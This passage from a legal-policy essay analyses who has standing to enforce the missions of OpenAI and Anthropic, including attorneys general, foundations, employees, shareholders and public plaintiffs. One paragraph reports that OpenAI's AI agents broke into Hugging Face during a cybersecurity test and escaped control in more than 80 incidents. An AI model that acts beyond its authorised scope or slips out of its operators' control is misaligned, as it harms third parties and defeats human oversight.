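The foundation would have had a stronger case on the seriousness of the misconduct. Giving up control of the company it was set up to govern is about as large a change as a charity can make. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing. Chan Loui understood it to be arguing that it was pursuing the same purpose by a different method, and in a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. Those arguments would have been a defence at trial, but not a strong reason to deny the foundation standing.

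The foundation could easily have justified a request for an order keeping the nonprofit in control until a trial. Musk wanted something close to this, but unlike him, the foundation would not have owned a competitor that stood to gain.

So the foundation would have had a good case on the last two conditions, an uncertain one on the second and a poor one on the first. It would still have lacked a stake of its own, which would have been a bigger problem in the federal court where Musk sued. Morrison explains that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could redress. She argues that derivative suits avoid this problem because the injury is the charity's, but a foundation would first need the right to sue on OpenAI's behalf. State courts do not have to apply the federal rule, so suing in one would have been safer.

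### The same foundation after October 2025

By the end of October 2025, both attorneys general had agreed terms with OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. Under the memorandum the California Attorney General signed, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter.

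Critics found the terms too weak. According to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, the old structure put the mission ahead of profit in general, while the new one does so only for safety and security decisions. The nonprofit also used to have management-level control, but outside safety matters it can now only appoint and remove the company's directors.

A safety foundation could make the same complaint in court, but it would only be claiming that the attorneys general had bargained badly, which would not show that they had failed to act. The Hershey alumni had a stronger complaint, because their attorney general had given up terms he had already won, but they still lost.

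The foundation also could not easily enforce the California terms, because it is not a party to the memorandum. No clause expressly forbids outsiders from enforcing them, but the parties agreed to take their disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and Bonta entered into the agreement on behalf of the people of California. A foundation that tried to enforce the terms for the public would be claiming his role. It could do more by giving him evidence, because his decision not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and he reserved all his rights.

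Bonta has since sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, alleging in a complaint filed on 16 November 2026 that they had misled and endangered the public. In July OpenAI's AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little human direction, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted two and a half days. It adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had made 27 public.

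Bonta's suit makes it very hard to say that the state is not acting. But the claims Xinhua reports, unfair competition and public nuisance, do not depend on OpenAI's charitable purpose, and Bonta could bring them against an ordinary company. A safety foundation could therefore still argue that nobody is enforcing the charity's own duties, for example by asking whether its safety committee should have halted the experiments. It could add that the state's suit may even shrink the charitable assets, because Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, including the OpenAI Foundation.

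The argument is clever, but a judge would probably reject it. An attorney general can choose which of his powers to use, and Bonta may have picked the claims that are easiest to prove. He could also add a charity claim later. The foundation would have a better chance if he settled and gave up charity claims he had never investigated, though *Hershey* suggests even this might not be enough.

### Objections to a special-interest plaintiff

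The special-interest doctrine works best for small groups, but Delaware's Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity, whom its attorney general represents, as "all of humanity". If a safety foundation has a special interest in the charity's purpose, so might a trade union, a church or a think tank allied with a rival developer.

Defenders of wider standing can reply that the type of dispute matters more than the size of the class. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, like the sale of the Edes Home, was a single event that could not have produced endless suits. But the *Hooker* court required a limited class as well as a fundamental change, so judges would have to drop the first requirement to accept this reply. Morrison would let a charity's beneficiaries sue in general, and would rely on the strict procedural rules for derivative suits to screen out bad cases. She would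 identify the beneficiaries from the charity's organizing documents, which in OpenAI's case would make humanity the beneficiary.

Chan Loui's idea of appointment would help here, because the number of possible plaintiffs would not matter if a judge picked one suitable body to represent the public. The Hershey alumni asked for something similar, a guardian to represent the trust's interests in court, but the request failed because they lost on standing. A legislature could create such a procedure, with criteria for choosing the plaintiff, more easily than a court could improvise one.

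Another objection is that judges cannot tell whether racing to build advanced AI serves humanity. Chan Loui understood OpenAI's defence in 2025 to be that it had to get there before bad actors did, and needed outside capital to do so. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that courts do not normally decide such questions. Chan Loui was sceptical of the defence and asked why the public should agree that OpenAI was the best actor, but she did not claim that a court could settle the question.

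This limits what a suit could achieve, equally so when the attorney general is the plaintiff, but it still leaves a good deal for a court to decide. A judge can determine whether a charity gave up control that its founding documents required it to keep, or whether directors with a conflict of interest voted for a deal, without a theory of AI competition. Chan Loui thought that OpenAI's original plan would have forced it to rewrite its stated purpose, because that purpose did not include making grants. A judge can check that by reading the certificate of incorporation. A challenge to the pace of research would be much less likely to succeed, since courts presume that directors made their decisions carefully and in good faith. Now that the restructuring is complete, more of the likely disputes are of this second kind.

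A second enforcer could undo a settlement the state has reached. A company that expects another plaintiff to sue after it settles with the attorneys general has less reason to concede anything, and the public could end up with weaker terms.

The Corcoran case suggests that the danger is manageable. The attorney general had endorsed the merger, but Okun heard the nine opponents and still approved the deal within a month. He heard them before the deal was final, however, while a suit against OpenAI now would come more than a year after its deal closed, when investors and employees have relied on it. A court could reduce the harm by leaving the 2025 terms alone and hearing only claims about later conduct, such as a safety committee that stops doing its job. The memorandum would not prevent such a suit, because it does not settle the parties' rights in other litigation.

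## Employees, shareholders and the public as enforcers

### Former staff as friends of the court

Judge Okun allowed current staff, but not former employees, to be heard on the Corcoran merger. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees sought a more limited role in Musk's case. Through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, they asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to read their brief as friends of the court, who offer information or argument without becoming parties. They called the nonprofit's control of the business a "fundamental safeguard" of the mission and said it had helped OpenAI recruit.

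The judge refused the brief in a footnote to her ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss, writing that it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. On such a motion, a judge takes the plaintiff's version of the facts as true and decides only whether it would amount to a legal claim, so first-hand accounts of OpenAI would have added little. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, though at that point Musk wanted an injunction and the effect on the public was directly in question.

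Even if the judge had accepted the brief, the twelve who filed it would have had no power over the case. A friend of the court does not need standing because it asks for nothing for itself. It cannot demand documents, choose the remedy, reject a settlement or appeal, and its argument has no effect if the party it supports loses on other grounds, as Musk did. A month later, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the brief to Bonta as evidence that the 2019 structure had protected the mission.

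No scholar appears to have developed a proposal to let employees sue over a mission simply because they are employees. The closest thing is a request in the April 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, which ten former OpenAI employees signed, that OpenAI's duty be enforceable by at least "the attorneys general, directors, and parties with a special interest in the matter". The letter does not specify whether employees would qualify.

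The argument for letting employees sue would be the one that persuaded the *Holt* court to hear trustees, that they see wrongdoing at first hand. An engineer may know about a rushed safety test long before any director does. But trustees are few and have a legal duty to the charity, while OpenAI has thousands of employees, many of whom own part of the business. In November 2023 nearly all of them backed Altman against the directors who had dismissed him and whose job was to guard the mission. Nonprofits and labour leaders who petitioned Bonta in April 2025 attributed this to the employees' financial stakes, a claim OpenAI called outrageous and unsupported. Whatever the employees' motive, their support for Altman means that a right to sue would mostly serve dissenters, and judges would need some way to tell a serious breach from an ordinary quarrel at work.

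California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. It lets those staff sue over retaliation, but they still cannot sue over the mission.

### The balancing duty

Employees who own stock have another option. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the public benefit, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

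The balancing duty mostly gives directors more discretion. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk with a public forum, refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have had more room to refuse.

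Enforcing the duty against directors is much harder. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to members of the public who would gain from the benefit. A court must uphold a balancing decision if it was informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. The experts Ortutay interviewed said that Anthropic's filings leave the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society, so a plaintiff would also struggle to identify a standard the directors had failed to meet.

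*A Strong First Step* (2025), a law review article on public benefit corporations, likewise expects the duty to be difficult to enforce because judges defer to boards. It still sees some value in the form, because companies often behave as though the law required them to maximise profit, whether or not it does, and a different legal message might change their conduct without lawsuits. That argument is plausible for a company under moderate pressure but less reassuring for one that has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors who expect a return.

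### Section 367 and Anthropic's listing

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is either 2% or stock with a market value of $2 million on the day they sue, whichever is less.

The second figure, $2 million, makes a large difference for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Two percent of that is $35 billion, which very few investors in the world could hold. Listing reduced the stake needed to sue from that amount to $2 million, a factor of 17,500. An investor can reach $2 million with about 0.0001% of the company, or some 20,600 shares at that day's closing price of about $97.

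While OpenAI stays private, a shareholder would need a stake worth about $10 billion to meet the rule's threshold. This is based on the company's value in October 2025, when the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion and the whole company about $500 billion. Apart from the Foundation, only Microsoft and perhaps a few very large investors could meet the threshold.

Many long-serving Anthropic employees could probably meet the $2 million threshold alone. Others could sue together, since the statute adds up the plaintiffs' holdings, so twenty employees with $100,000 each in stock would be enough. They would need to own shares, and unexercised options would not count. If they sued derivatively, they would also face much the same preconditions as a charity's members under section 5142. They could not sell all their shares during the suit, because the company-law rule that the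 *Turner* court refused to apply to charity directors does apply to them.

An employee who thinks Anthropic is neglecting its mission may now be able to sue, while an employee of the OpenAI Foundation cannot. But any hedge fund could use the same route to argue that directors had given safety too much weight and shareholders too little, and it would have more money than the employee to spend on the case.

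Ordinary shareholders might also fail to defend a mission even if most of them cared about it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who both signed the April letter on OpenAI, use the term "amoral drift" for what happens when many small shareholders each choose money over conscience because no single decision changes the outcome. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter, applies the term to AI developers. Employees may be less prone to it because they work on the technology, but they have a larger share of their wealth at stake than a diversified fund does.

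Public companies also answer to securities law, which has no 2% rule. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute. Lévesque finds that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests, whatever their legal form. In *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary published before the report, Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also counts shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies among the tools advocates can use.

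Securities suits depend on what a company has told investors. If Anthropic told investors that it ran a particular safety test before each release and it did not, people who bought the stock might sue for their losses. They would recover money for themselves, and the company could avoid the next suit by promising less. Courts also tend to treat broad aspirations as too vague for anyone to rely on. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

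### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors through a special class of stock. They are supposed to keep the board attentive to the mission, which raises the question of who can act if they don't.

In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic named as enforcers the company itself and groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. It did not publish the required percentage or period. The trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so members of the public cannot sue as beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general might argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable and falls under her supervision, but nobody seems to have tested this.

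According to the same account, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's enforcers would therefore come from the group that can rewrite it. The company is also unlikely to sue, because the trustees exist to check its board.

### Whether a PBC weakens public enforcement

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring objected partly because of these limits. Under the old structure, the attorneys general could supervise the whole business through the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain argued in April 2025 that a PBC would replace this oversight with a duty that only shareholders could enforce, and that shareholders have strong financial reasons to push for higher returns. In a follow-up letter that May, it called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", because no shareholder had enforced one in any reported case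 since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier.

By then OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In response to the separate petition from nonprofits and labour leaders, OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. It argued that the PBC would be accountable to investors and still follow the mission under the nonprofit's oversight. It also said it had little choice, because many investors had declined to invest in the old structure and others had made their funding conditional on changing it.

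The May letter answered the point about appointments well. A director chosen by the nonprofit still has a PBC director's duties, which include considering the shareholders' interests. If the nonprofit dismissed her for favouring profit, her successor would have the same duties and face the same facts, and might have to make the same decision. The power to choose directors therefore gives the nonprofit less control than it seems to, unless the PBC's charter puts the mission first.

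The attorneys general accepted part of this argument in their 2025 terms, which put the mission first for safety and security but not for other decisions, such as lobbying. In its November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain concluded that the states now have a narrower formal role but may supervise more in practice, because OpenAI must meet specific terms and report to them regularly. It still saw weaknesses, because other shareholders can remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, and all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board.

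With 26% of the stock, the Foundation holds more than enough to sue the PBC's directors under section 367 for neglecting the public benefit, and an attorney general could press it to do so. But because the two boards overlap, the Foundation's directors would have to authorise a suit against themselves.

### An independent enforcer

Two people behind the letters, Michael Dorff and Tyler Whitmer, wanted somebody "truly independent" to be able to enforce the priority of OpenAI's mission. Dorff is a scholar of PBCs at UCLA, and Whitmer runs the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) suggested either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts, with the resources and incentives to protect the public. They also wanted the PBC's charter to define what it means for AGI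 to be safe and to benefit everyone, which would give the enforcer a definite standard.

The 2025 agreements partly achieved the first version, since the attorneys general can now hold OpenAI to written terms. Nobody has created the commission, and the proposal does not specify who would appoint the experts, who would pay them, or what they could ask a court to do. An expert body would address one objection to special-interest plaintiffs, that judges cannot tell whether a given AI strategy serves humanity. It would also avoid rival plaintiffs, because the charter would name only one.

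Delaware lets a company write almost any governance rule into its charter, provided the rule does not conflict with state law. But section 367 of the state's corporation law reserves suits over the balancing duty for substantial shareholders, so a commission without stock might be unable to sue over that duty. A company could give the commission enough shares to qualify, or sign a contract that the commission could enforce in its own right. Either option would need the company's agreement, and OpenAI had the most reason to agree while it still needed the attorneys general not to object.

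### Suits by members of the public

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI despite having none of these connections to it. Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. Hunt alleged public nuisance, breach of the public trust doctrine (a state's duty to protect shared resources) and three kinds of product liability. OpenAI replied that Hunt had not suffered a sufficient injury and that the complaint raised policy questions a court could not resolve, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

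The court dismissed the case in September 2025 for lack of standing. Hunt had argued that specialised knowledge of AI safety created a personal stake, but Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), lists precedents holding that expertise is not an injury. The Hershey alumni lost on much the same ground. The judge let Hunt rewrite every claim except the one under the public trust doctrine, which binds states, not private companies. Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked for an immediate order against the company. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond.

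A larger suit followed on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Whitmer is one of their lawyers. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Nagle reports that they cite cyberattacks and catastrophic risks as grounds (2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*).

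The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with OpenAI's July break-in and similar incidents, then cites the companies' own warnings. These include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint treats developing AGI and self-improving AI as unlawful business practices. No court had ruled on the complaint a day after it was filed.

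California's unfair competition law once let anybody sue on behalf of the general public. Voters ended that in 2004 with Proposition 64, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses for clients who had lost nothing. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Public prosecutors such as Attorney General Bonta are exempt from this requirement.

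Nonprofits can still have standing. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The time has to serve a mission the group already had, and work on the lawsuit does not count. The four plaintiffs can probably show that they diverted staff to deal with AI incidents, so they have a better chance of being heard in state court than Hunt had in federal court. Winning a freeze would be far harder, because a judge could accept that a group lost some staff time and still doubt that the loss justifies halting an industry.

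Neither case would settle who may enforce a mission. Both are suits over harm, which depend on whether a company injured somebody or broke a law that binds everyone, and such suits work equally well against Google and Meta, which have no charitable purpose. A suit over a mission could succeed even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the company had departed from its own founding documents. Hunt's case came closer to combining the two, because it also alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety, according to Mealey's. But the claims were for nuisance and defective products, so the alleged abandonment was at most evidence for them.

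A future plaintiff could try to enforce the mission under the unfair competition law, which allows suits over business practices that violate other statutes, by arguing that a breach of charitable trust is such a practice. OpenAI would probably defeat the claim by answering that section 5142 already lists who may sue over such a breach, and that a general statute cannot be used to get around the list.

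### The objection to private suits

Critics of AI litigation still share the worry behind Proposition 64. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a centre-left think tank in Washington, opposes new private rights to sue in AI regulation. It argues that earlier ones led to abusive suits that enriched lawyers without helping consumers or employees, and that people harmed by AI can already seek a remedy. It would allow private suits only by people injured by the alleged wrongdoing.

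There are good reasons to let only injured parties sue over harm. Hunt would fail that test, and the four nonprofits might pass only on a technical view of injury. But the paper is about regulating AI and takes no position on charities, and its reasoning does not easily apply to them. A charity that drifts from a purpose meant to benefit everyone may injure no one in particular, so under this rule only the state could enforce that purpose. People who trust attorneys general will accept that result. Others could address the concern about abuse by limiting what a plaintiff can gain. A suit that can only restore assets to the charity or make its directors follow its charter offers little to a lawyer looking for a quick settlement, especially if the plaintiff cannot recover legal fees without winning.
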